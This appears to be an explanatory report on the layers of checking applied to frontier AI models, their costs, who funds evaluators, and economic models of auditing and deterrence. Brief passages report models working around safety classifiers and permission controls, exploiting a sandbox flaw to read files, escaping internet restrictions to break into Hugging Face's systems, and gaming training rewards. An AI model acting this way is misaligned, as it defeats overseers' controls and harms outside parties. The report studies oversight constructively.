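# Who pays for layered AI verification, and when developers skip steps

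## The layers of checking between training an AI model and using it

Layered verification is a series of separate checks on an AI model or its developer, each of which should catch what the others miss. The developer runs some of the checks, and outside organisations and governments run others. The checks start during training and continue after the public starts using the model. An intermediate layer is a check that comes between the developer's first automated tests and the final decision to release or use the model.

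Two ideas from economics help explain why anyone would pay for such checks, or decline to. The first is an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in a decision. If criminals use a new model to break into a hospital's computers, patients suffer although they had no say in its release, and they benefit without paying if a test exposes the danger in time. The second is hidden information, a gap between what one side knows and what the other can find out. A developer knows how it trained its model, which tests it ran and how long its staff had to run them, while customers, insurers and legislators know mainly what the developer chooses to publish.

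### One model's path from training to use

Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the American developer Anthropic, went through most of these layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report of more than 200 pages dated 1 September, describes how the company tested the model. Anthropic released it in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

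Automated tests begin during training. Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. One version is "helpful-only", meaning that it has no safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. The tests produce scores and show the trend from one snapshot to the next. Monitors also look for problems in the training itself, such as a model gaming its tasks for a higher reward. These results help developers decide whether to continue training, and under what conditions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI also paused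 its largest runs of this kind until better safeguards were in place.

The developer next runs fuller internal evaluations of the finished or nearly finished model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes two stages. The developer first asks whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could contribute to severe harm. If it has, the developer asks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to proceed.

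Applying Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons takes a lot of judgement. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening at gene synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Biology experts who tried to extract dangerous help gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model may have crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, which covers novel weapons, and it kept the previous model's biological safeguards. Internal evaluations thus help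 determine which safeguards a model ships with and who may use it without them.

Employees often use a model before the public does, and this early use is another check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for three stages: sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests (of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after external release. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs from internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations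 from what it had learned.

Internal reviewers use the test results and proposed safeguards to decide whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. The leaders who make the final decision before release are therefore also responsible for the company's sales and schedule.

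A company can add a more independent check by setting up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things such a team could examine: the model, the technical systems around it (access controls, logs, incident response), and the governance that authorises its use. The paper reports little evidence that anyone was yet providing company-wide assurance of governance.

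In third-party evaluation, outside organisations test a developer's model. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 in-house, but it also gave outside evaluators versions with and without training against harmful behaviour, and used their findings in its risk assessment and launch decision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested whether the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's judgement that this risk was low. Another outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to access.

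The Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs that outside evaluators do. They may confirm the developer's own work by re-running tests or by checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. They may test the model with their own methods. Or they may lend the developer expertise and extra staff, which helps it test but does little to verify its claims. Re-running tests often reveals errors in the original work, such as scores that shift when a tester slightly rewords a question.

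Government testers can add knowledge that companies lack, especially in classified fields. An earlier Anthropic system card lists biological testing with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, separately from its third-party assessments. The government supplies specialists and sensitive data, the developer supplies the model, and the findings inform the safeguards and the release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues for combining internal, third-party and government testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Any test that waits for the finished model can come too late. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

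After release, the developer watches real use, because no laboratory can reproduce everything that millions of people will ask of a model. Sheahan (2026), who works at OpenAI, points out in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only at this stage, and uses reasoning models to find them from the way users respond. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish monitoring, which means observing a system's behaviour against a benchmark, from intervening, which means acting on what the monitor shows. An intervention may correct one answer on the spot or send the whole system back for retraining. Monitoring turns conversations, user complaints and reported attacks into alerts and diagnoses, which help the developer decide whether to block a request, tighten a safeguard or change the model.

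### How deep an outside check goes

Publishing more would narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what outsiders know, but it cannot close it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic has begun to give a team from METR access close to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. Evaluators who work inside a developer in this way are called embedded evaluators, and they are a recent addition. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that third parties had until then mostly tested models before release and through external interfaces.

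Two outside checks can therefore have the same name but support very different conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, by sending inputs and reading outputs; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
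| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; records of training, computing use and decisions; staff across several departments | Negligence; favourable results that the company picked out; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
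| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The two lower levels differ mostly in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements and can report, for instance, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a certain ability. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. An auditor at either level can find mistakes but is unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive, which requires the access given at the two higher levels.

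Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor may assess a product correctly and still misjudge the company, because a riskier model is running internally or an engineer has since relaxed a filter. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor treats one part as if it stood for the whole. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Employee-like access, such as METR now has at Anthropic, provides much of what an AAL-2 audit requires, though the level depends on what the evaluators verify for themselves.

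### The three costs of a check

The most visible demands of checking are for money and computing power. Of the three kinds of internal audit that Gomez and colleagues compare, audits of the model itself cost the most. They need scarce specialists and dedicated equipment, and auditors must repeat them often because new ways of getting around safeguards soon make old results unreliable. Ordinary IT and security auditors can help audit the surrounding systems. Governance audits need little special equipment, and their findings last longest.

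Besides the cost of running a check, a developer may face a delay cost, which is what it loses for each day the check holds up a release or a training run. Even an inexpensive test can have a large delay cost. Model audits also have high delay costs because a release may have to wait for the result, whereas a review of board procedures can proceed alongside the engineers' work. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues estimated that major releases were roughly 110 days apart. An AAL-2 audit takes months at least, so a developer that waited for a complete one before every launch could have its next model ready before the auditors had finished with the last.

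Third, an audit can expose a developer's secrets. An auditor may need to see training data, security documents or even the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Auditors who work for several developers might also carry knowledge from one to another. Companies can reduce these risks by having auditors work on the premises or on monitored devices, or by building secure environments where auditors can run tests without taking anything away. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a developer sometimes cannot safely share enough for an outsider to repeat its tests.

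Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. Testing through the ordinary user interface exposes few secrets, but it still requires specialists and may delay a launch. Secure environments protect secrets but take money and time to build. Auditors employed by the company limit the exposure but lose some independence. Someone else can pay the evaluator, but the developer still bears the delay and the exposure, while much of the benefit from a safer model goes to people outside the company as an externality.

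### Four ways to skip a step

A developer can avoid these costs by skipping a check without announcing it. Skipping a check means omitting it, shortening it, narrowing its scope, or postponing it until after the decision it was meant to inform.

The simplest way to reduce checking is to omit a step. Anthropic says that, for models that do not advance the frontier, it may omit laborious work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. If that is right, omitting the trials loses little of value, so a skipped step is not in itself proof of carelessness. But the company is judging the value of the evidence before anyone has gathered it.

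A developer can shorten a check instead of skipping it. Suppose an evaluator plans to spend three weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, but the developer allows only one. The evaluator can still report that it found no serious weakness, but that result is based on a third of the planned testing.

A developer can narrow a check without changing its timetable by limiting what the evaluator may examine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive.

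A developer can run a required check in full but too late. Many developers' safety policies specify when evaluations must take place, during training, before deployment or afterwards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Suppose a policy requires a test before employees start to use a model, but the company runs it weeks later, just before the public launch. Even if the test is thorough and its result is sound, employees have already been exposed to any risk it was supposed to rule out.

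Outsiders are most likely to notice when a developer omits a test entirely, because a test that appeared in the last system card is missing from the new one. A shortened or narrowed test still produces a result under the same heading, so readers can't tell it from the full version unless the developer or the evaluator discloses the hours worked and the access granted.

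## Who carries out each layer and who pays for it now

Developers carry out and pay for most of the checks on their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, matched every evaluation in 75 public system cards from frontier developers to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. An average card therefore cites about seven evaluations, roughly five run by the developer and two by somebody else.

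There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in several developers' cards. Some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports them, and the researchers found this concentration significantly greater than chance would produce. The map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose, so other links may exist. It also counts a short automated test the same as a month of specialist work, so 68% of the evaluations may not be 68% of the cost.

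| Layer | Who does the work | Who pays the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The developer, often with benchmarks that others built | The developer, which sometimes pays for the benchmark too |
| Internal evaluation and review | The developer's staff | The developer |
| Third-party testing | Small specialist groups such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular | Donors, developers or both |
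| Embedded evaluation | Specialist groups and, at Anthropic, the consultancy Accenture | Donors in METR's case; Anthropic and Accenture in Accenture's |
| Government testing | Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Taxpayers, while the developer supplies the model |
| Monitoring after release | The developer | The developer |

### Automated tests and the price of good questions

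Computers run automated tests, but people have to write the questions and check the answers, which costs money. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders because producing good questions on that scale takes substantial resources. OpenAI, whose own models the benchmark publicly measures, owns the 300 questions and can see the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50.

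*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a small economic model to explain why private producers would spend too little on benchmarks. Let I be the investment in a benchmark, C(I) its cost, B the benchmark's validity (how well it separates stronger AI systems from weaker ones) and V(B) the value of that validity to society. The best investment for society maximises V(B) − C(I). Because anyone can read the published scores without paying, the producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it chooses the investment that maximises αV(B) − C(I).

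If α is one quarter, the producer stops spending when another dollar would add less than four dollars of public value, although society would gain from any dollar that adds more than one. This is the simplest form of the externality from the economics of checking.

Benchmarks also lose validity as AI improves. A question best distinguishes two AI systems when its difficulty is close to what the leading systems can manage, because they all pass much easier questions and fail much harder ones. In Esposito and Zhang's equations, a score equals a system's true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise divided by the benchmark's validity, B, so the noise doubles when validity halves. To restore validity, the producer needs harder questions, which few experts can write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of such questions rises ever faster as AI improves. That assumption may fail if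 AI systems learn to write and check good questions themselves. The argument about underinvestment would still hold, since it requires only that α is below one.

The developer pays for the other internal layers mainly through salaries and computing power. Outsiders aren't billed for any of this, so they can't easily tell how much a developer spends on checking or when it starts spending less.

### Outside evaluators: donations, fees and free computing power

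Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that the private part of the third-party layer consists of a few specialised groups, many of which focus on particular risks. METR, among the best known, depends mostly on donations. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR also thanks foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

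Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, lists METR's operating budget for 2025 as $8.2 million and its revenue as $13.6 million. No single source supplied half or more of that revenue. The entry is a machine-written summary, so the figures are best read as a rough guide to METR's size.

METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers charge for use of their models. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so developers subsidise more than the tests of their own models.

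Some of this help has no market price. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a technical setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). A donor could pay for ordinary use of a public model, but only the developer can supply a version without safeguards or reveal reasoning it normally hides. Even an evaluator with ample donations therefore needs the developer's cooperation.

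Relying on donations also limits how many people an evaluator can hire. METR's founder wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that fundraising constrained hiring to some degree, especially because pay at AI companies was rising fast. Developers and evaluators want many of the same specialists, so when a developer raises salaries, checking its work also becomes more expensive.

Evaluators disagree about whose donations to accept. The founder's post left METR open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, within limits, but METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, has accepted such donations. Its founder, Miles Brundage, regards them as a sign that people who know the companies want more accountability. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief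 launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to support 14 staff. AVERI's other funders include Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the AI Underwriting Company.

Grant income can vary sharply from year to year. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests methods for keeping AI under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that draws on tax filings. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024. A nonprofit may record a multi-year grant all at once, so one year of low revenue doesn't prove that its donors have left. But Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, which shows that it was covering part of its spending from reserves.

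*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls this funding brittle because philanthropy is unpredictable and many assessors are small enough to become dependent on one developer's contracts. It proposes a pooled fund that the large companies would pay into.

Developers already pay some evaluators. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unfinished models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged assessments of areas including deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. According to a summary of OpenAI's terms on the blog of Stan Ventures, a marketing company, assessors receive either money or subsidised computing power, and neither depends on whether the results are favourable. Such a rule removes the most direct incentive to please the company, though an assessor may still hope for another contract.

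An evaluator can also have a financial interest in AI without being paid by the developer it studies. Epoch AI charges its partners at least as much as industry consultants would and spends any profit on its mission, mainly its public research. It also holds semiconductor and AI stocks in a diversified portfolio, so its reserves tend to grow when the industry does well.

### Accenture's billion and the embedded evaluators

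The AI developer Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation, the largest sum yet announced for such work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September 2026 that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work on testing models and their safeguards.

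If each company spread its share evenly, it would spend $200 million a year, about 24 times METR's operating budget for 2025. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because building capacity may include training staff and developing tools as well as checking Anthropic's models. *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, describes the companies as "committing" the money, while Anthropic's announcement uses the weaker word "expect".

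Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer money from a pooled fund or government, but that neither source exists yet, so it will fund the work directly. This is an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor.

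Accenture is also an Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture serves businesses and governments in many industries, so it can survive the loss of one client more easily than a small specialist group can, though it may still have reasons to keep that client content.

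OpenAI has chosen several smaller evaluators instead. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Donors pay for METR's general operations, and it takes no money from companies. The other three have commercial sides. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models, while Apollo Research and Transluce offer software tools that may bring in income besides grants and fees.

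The time that evaluators spend inside a developer gives an idea of what such checks cost:

- METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, took one person three weeks, according to GovAI.
- METR and Redwood Research later spent six days on site at OpenAI after an incident.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.
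- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) promises a team of six for four months.

If all six people on Apollo Research's pilot work full time, it will take 24 person-months, while METR's work at Anthropic took less than one. The shorter visits had limits. METR's evaluator attacked only a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, but found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The incident at OpenAI was so large that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also couldn't query the model involved. More money would have eased the shortage of analysts, but only OpenAI could have granted access to the model.

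Embedded assessment takes up the developer's staff time even when somebody else pays the evaluators. Engineers have to explain their systems, and lawyers have to negotiate terms. GovAI warns that this may slow or displace other work. To reduce the burden, it suggests standard contracts and a dedicated liaison at the company.

### Governments as testers and funders

Taxpayers fund public institutes that test models themselves, such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. They also help fund private evaluators. METR, for example, receives donations from the UK institute and income from the European AI Office. A government institute's total budget would overstate what it spends on testing a particular model, because the budget also covers research and support for other organizations.

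Some governments may prefer to make developers pay. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire independent auditors starting in January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### How checking compares with development spending

Developers spend far more than evaluators. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025, the leading companies' capital expenditures ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. Contributing 0.05% of that would have cost each company roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what S&P 500 companies pay on average for a financial audit. METR's operating budget for 2025 was less than $10 million. The $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest equals 0.2% to about 1% of capital expenditures in that range.

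Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, by mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of model output a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a working year of 250 days, the higher figure comes to at least $1.75 million per researcher. METR's operating budget for 2025 would have covered fewer than five such researchers. These amounts are based on the prices that outside customers pay. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but even at half the price, METR's budget would have covered fewer than ten.

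Developers' spending on safety is harder to measure. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. That share includes research on both capabilities and safety, which overlap because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful. Gan's economic model starts from a split of 50% for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The 5% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't measure any developer's spending. Evaluation would be only part of a safety budget.

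Public targets have been much higher. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The pledge did not cover later purchases, so if OpenAI's computing power doubled, the same commitment would equal 10% of the total. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

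### Who bears each cost in the end

The organisation that pays for a check may pass the cost on. When a developer pays, its shareholders earn less unless it can charge customers more, which is difficult if a rival offers a similar model at a lower price. Accenture's shareholders also bear a risk, because the consultancy is investing in capacity that other clients may not want. Its shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors liked the plan.

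Even if prices don't change, customers may face slower service or tighter usage limits, because a computer chip running a safety test can't serve them at the same time. Gan compares this with taking the computing power from capabilities research instead. Customers then keep their current service but wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the research will free up once it reaches its goal.

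Gan compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from research on capabilities, based on how much service customers lose for a given reduction in risk. Under the baseline assumptions, customers lose less if the computing power is taken from them, provided that what research later releases can serve them at once. If it can't, they lose little from a delay, and taking computing power from research is better. Taking it from research also becomes better when research uses more than 64% of computing power, because a modest cut then slows progress less. The share in the developer's accounts is 73%, but this also includes safety work and internal use, so the case for taking computing power from research is weaker than that figure suggests.

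Developers' shareholders and customers can also end up supporting an evaluator that accepts no money from the industry, because developers may give it free tokens. Giving tokens to METR costs a developer little more than electricity if it has idle chips. But when demand exceeds capacity, as Anthropic has said it historically has, every free token displaces a sale or some of the developer's own research.

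Donors pay directly for much of METR's work, but US taxpayers cover part of the cost because METR is a registered charity there and donors who deduct their gifts pay less tax. Taxpayers, whether or not they use AI, also pay the full cost of the government institutes.

When nobody pays for an adequate check, outsiders bear the risk. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GovAI uses the incident to show what can happen when a developer's internal systems get little outside scrutiny.

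In one scenario from Gan's model, customers give up some AI services so that the developer can use the computing power for safety research, but everyone alive shares the reduction in risk, including people who have never used the product. Development at full speed carries a 25% chance of a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI. That chance falls to 14% if customers give up services worth about two months of their average use during the most rapid period of progress and the developer does much of the safety research early. These percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. They concern safety research as a whole, of which checking is one part.

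## When a check is worth paying for: costly state verification

A check is worth paying for if it changes what somebody does. A developer may fix a flaw that the check finds, or may avoid making a false claim because a check could expose it. Economists study this deterrent effect with models of costly state verification, in which one party knows a fact and another can learn it only by paying for an audit. They built the models to explain loans, insurance and taxes, and found that an auditor can often keep people honest by auditing only a fraction of their reports.

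### Which reports to audit

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend traced two simple, familiar contracts to the cost of finding out what had happened. A company that issues a bond promises a fixed payment however well its project turns out, unless it goes bankrupt. An insurance policy often has a deductible, so the customer bears small losses alone. If everyone could see every gain and loss, both sides would usually prefer payments that varied with them.

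In the version about a loan, an investor puts money into a company's project, whose return is uncertain. Events then follow in this order:

1. Before anyone knows the return, the two sides sign a contract. It sets the payment for each possible return and states which returns call for an audit.
2. The project ends, and only the company learns the return.
3. The company announces whether there will be an audit.
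4. If there is one, the company bears its cost. The investor learns the true return without error, and the company pays what the contract sets for that return.
5. If there is no audit, the company pays the smallest amount that the contract allows for any unaudited return.

Because of the last step, the unaudited payment must be a single fixed sum. If the contract set several, the company would always choose the lowest, and the investor could not object. If C is the fixed sum, g the payment after an audit and μ the cost of the audit, the company will ask for an audit only when it would pay less in total, which means g + μ is less than C.

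Townsend showed that, under certain assumptions about audit costs and attitudes to risk, the best contract requires an audit only when the company's return falls below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, the company pays in full and has no reason to lie about its return. Below it, the company needs relief, and the audit stops a prosperous company from claiming the same relief. A prosperous company that asked for an audit would still owe the full sum, plus the cost of the audit.

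Auditing only low reports saves money compared with a contract that gives the investor a share of the profit. Under that contract, a lower reported profit would always mean a lower payment, so the investor would have to audit every report. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and one project in ten falls below the cutoff. Auditing only the low reports then costs an average of $500,000 a project, instead of $5 million. The cutoff depends on the cost of an audit. In one of Townsend's examples, an audit uses up a share of the relief it secures. If that share is zero, the parties audit every return, and as it approaches 100% they audit almost none.

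For AI, the same reasoning favors auditing good news rather than bad. A borrower saves money by reporting a low return, whereas a developer saves money by reporting that its model is safe, because it can then release the model sooner or with fewer safeguards. A developer that reports a dangerous ability and accepts stricter safeguards has little reason to exaggerate. The claim most worth auditing in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was therefore that the model had stayed below the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

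### Why random audits can cost less

Townsend also found a weakness in his own result. In a second version of the model, the company reports its return and loses everything if an audit shows that it falsely reported a low one. When the investor audits every low report, that punishment is more than enough to deter lying, so the investor can audit somewhat fewer of them, chosen at random, and still deter it. Both sides can gain from the money saved. Townsend noted that government bank examiners and the US tax authority, the IRS, already chose some of their audits at random.

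Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied someone who demands payment from a person of unknown wealth, and found that the probability of an audit should fall as reported wealth rises. According to Duncan and Nolan (2017), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, Border and Sobel and another pair of economists, Mookherjee and Png, confirmed in the 1980s that random audits save resources, and recommended rewarding people whose audits show they reported truthfully. A reward makes honesty more attractive, so the auditor can rely less on punishment.

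An invented example shows how often an auditor must check. A developer knows that its model is unsafe, but it can gain $20 million by reporting that the model is safe. If an audit exposes the lie, the developer forfeits that gain and pays a penalty of $80 million. Let a be the probability of an audit, G the gain and P the penalty. The developer's expected profit from lying is (1 − a)G − aP, and lying stops paying when this is zero or less:

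a ≥ G / (G + P) = 20 / (20 + 80) = 20%

If an audit costs $5 million, auditing a fifth of "safe" reports costs an average of $1 million per report filed. If a law caps the penalty at $20 million, the auditor must check half of the reports.

| Penalty on top of losing the $20 million gain | Lowest audit probability that deters lying | Expected audit cost per "safe" report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $5 million |
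| $20 million | 50% | $2.5 million |
| $80 million | 20% | $1 million |
| $180 million | 10% | $500,000 |
| $800 million | 2.4% | about $120,000 |

Taken to its limit, this arithmetic leads to very rare audits and ruinous penalties. Townsend noted that if punishment could be made severe enough, the probability of an audit could fall almost to zero. The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime likewise implies that a rare, heavy fine deters as well as a frequent, light one if the expected fine is the same.

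In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this implication on small language models during training. A scoring program rates each answer, and the model shifts towards answers that score well, including some that only look good. The researchers audited a share of the answers, replacing each audited answer's score with a more reliable one and subtracting a fine if the original score was badly inflated. They varied the probability of an audit while keeping the expected fine constant.

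Frequent, mild audits worked better. When the probability of an audit rose from 2% to 20%, the trained model won about 4 percentage points more of its quality comparisons, while rare, severe audits did little better than no audits. Two features of the experiment limit how far these results apply to companies. Frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, so deterrence may explain only part of the improvement. And a model in training responds to the fines it receives, whereas a company can respond to the threat of a fine before anyone has paid one.

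### The auditor who has no reason to audit

The 20% rule works only if developers believe the auditor will carry it out. If they believe it and all report honestly, each audit costs $5 million and finds nothing, so the auditor would rather not pay for it. Once developers realise this, they have no reason to stay honest.

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, made this objection to models in which the IRS announces an audit policy before people file their tax returns. Once the returns arrive, the IRS will usually want to depart from the policy. Taxpayers foresee this and ignore such announcements as "empty threats". In the paper's own model, the taxpayer reports first, and the IRS then decides whether an audit is likely to bring in more than it costs.

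In the invented example, suppose catching a false report is worth $50 million to the auditor, perhaps because it prevents harm of that size. An audit costs $5 million and is worth $50 million × q on average, where q is the share of "safe" reports that are false. The auditor will pay for audits only if q is at least 10%.

Audits will then continue only if some developers keep lying. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have unsafe models. The other 70 truthfully report safe models, so about eight of the 30 must lie before false reports make up a tenth of all "safe" reports. If only five of the 100 have unsafe models, false reports can't reach a tenth even when all five lie, so the auditor never audits and every unsafe model passes as safe. An auditor who can't commit to auditing is therefore least likely to audit when unsafe models are rare.

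Honest people can add to this difficulty. Graetz and colleagues distinguish strategic taxpayers, who weigh the odds of an audit, from habitual compliers, who report correctly regardless. The more habitual compliers there are, the less an audit yields on average, and the easier it is for a strategic taxpayer to go unnoticed. A record of careful reporting by most AI developers could similarly weaken the case for auditing any of them.

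*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) examines a buyer who may audit a supplier's production costs but can't commit to doing so in advance. The contract can adapt to this, but some non-compliance remains, and audits are more likely than they would be if the buyer could make a binding promise.

### Why a larger penalty may not reduce lying

In a model called the inspection game, raising the penalty for false reports, as legislators often do, makes no difference to the amount of lying. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) is an early statement of this result, which follows from two conditions.

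A developer that sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth must expect the same profit from each, or it would always choose the more profitable one. Lying therefore brings an expected profit of zero, which gives an audit probability of a = G / (G + P). An auditor who checks only some reports must likewise expect to break even on an audit. If catching a lie is worth B and an audit costs K, then qB = K, so q = K / B.

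The penalty, P, appears only in the formula for audits. In the example, the auditor checks 20% of "safe" reports, and 10% of "safe" reports are false. If the penalty rises from $80 million to $180 million, lying is no longer profitable at the old audit rate, so developers lie less. But audits then catch too few false reports to cover their cost, so the auditor cuts them back until lying is profitable again. In the end, the auditor checks 10% of "safe" reports, and 10% are still false. Because the auditor checks fewer reports, the share of "safe" reports that are false and undetected rises from 8% to 9%.

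In this model, a government can reduce lying only by changing the auditor's incentives. Halving the cost of an audit to $2.5 million, or doubling the auditor's gain from catching a lie to $100 million, would halve the share of false reports to 5%. The auditor's incentives also depend on who pays it, especially if the audited company does.

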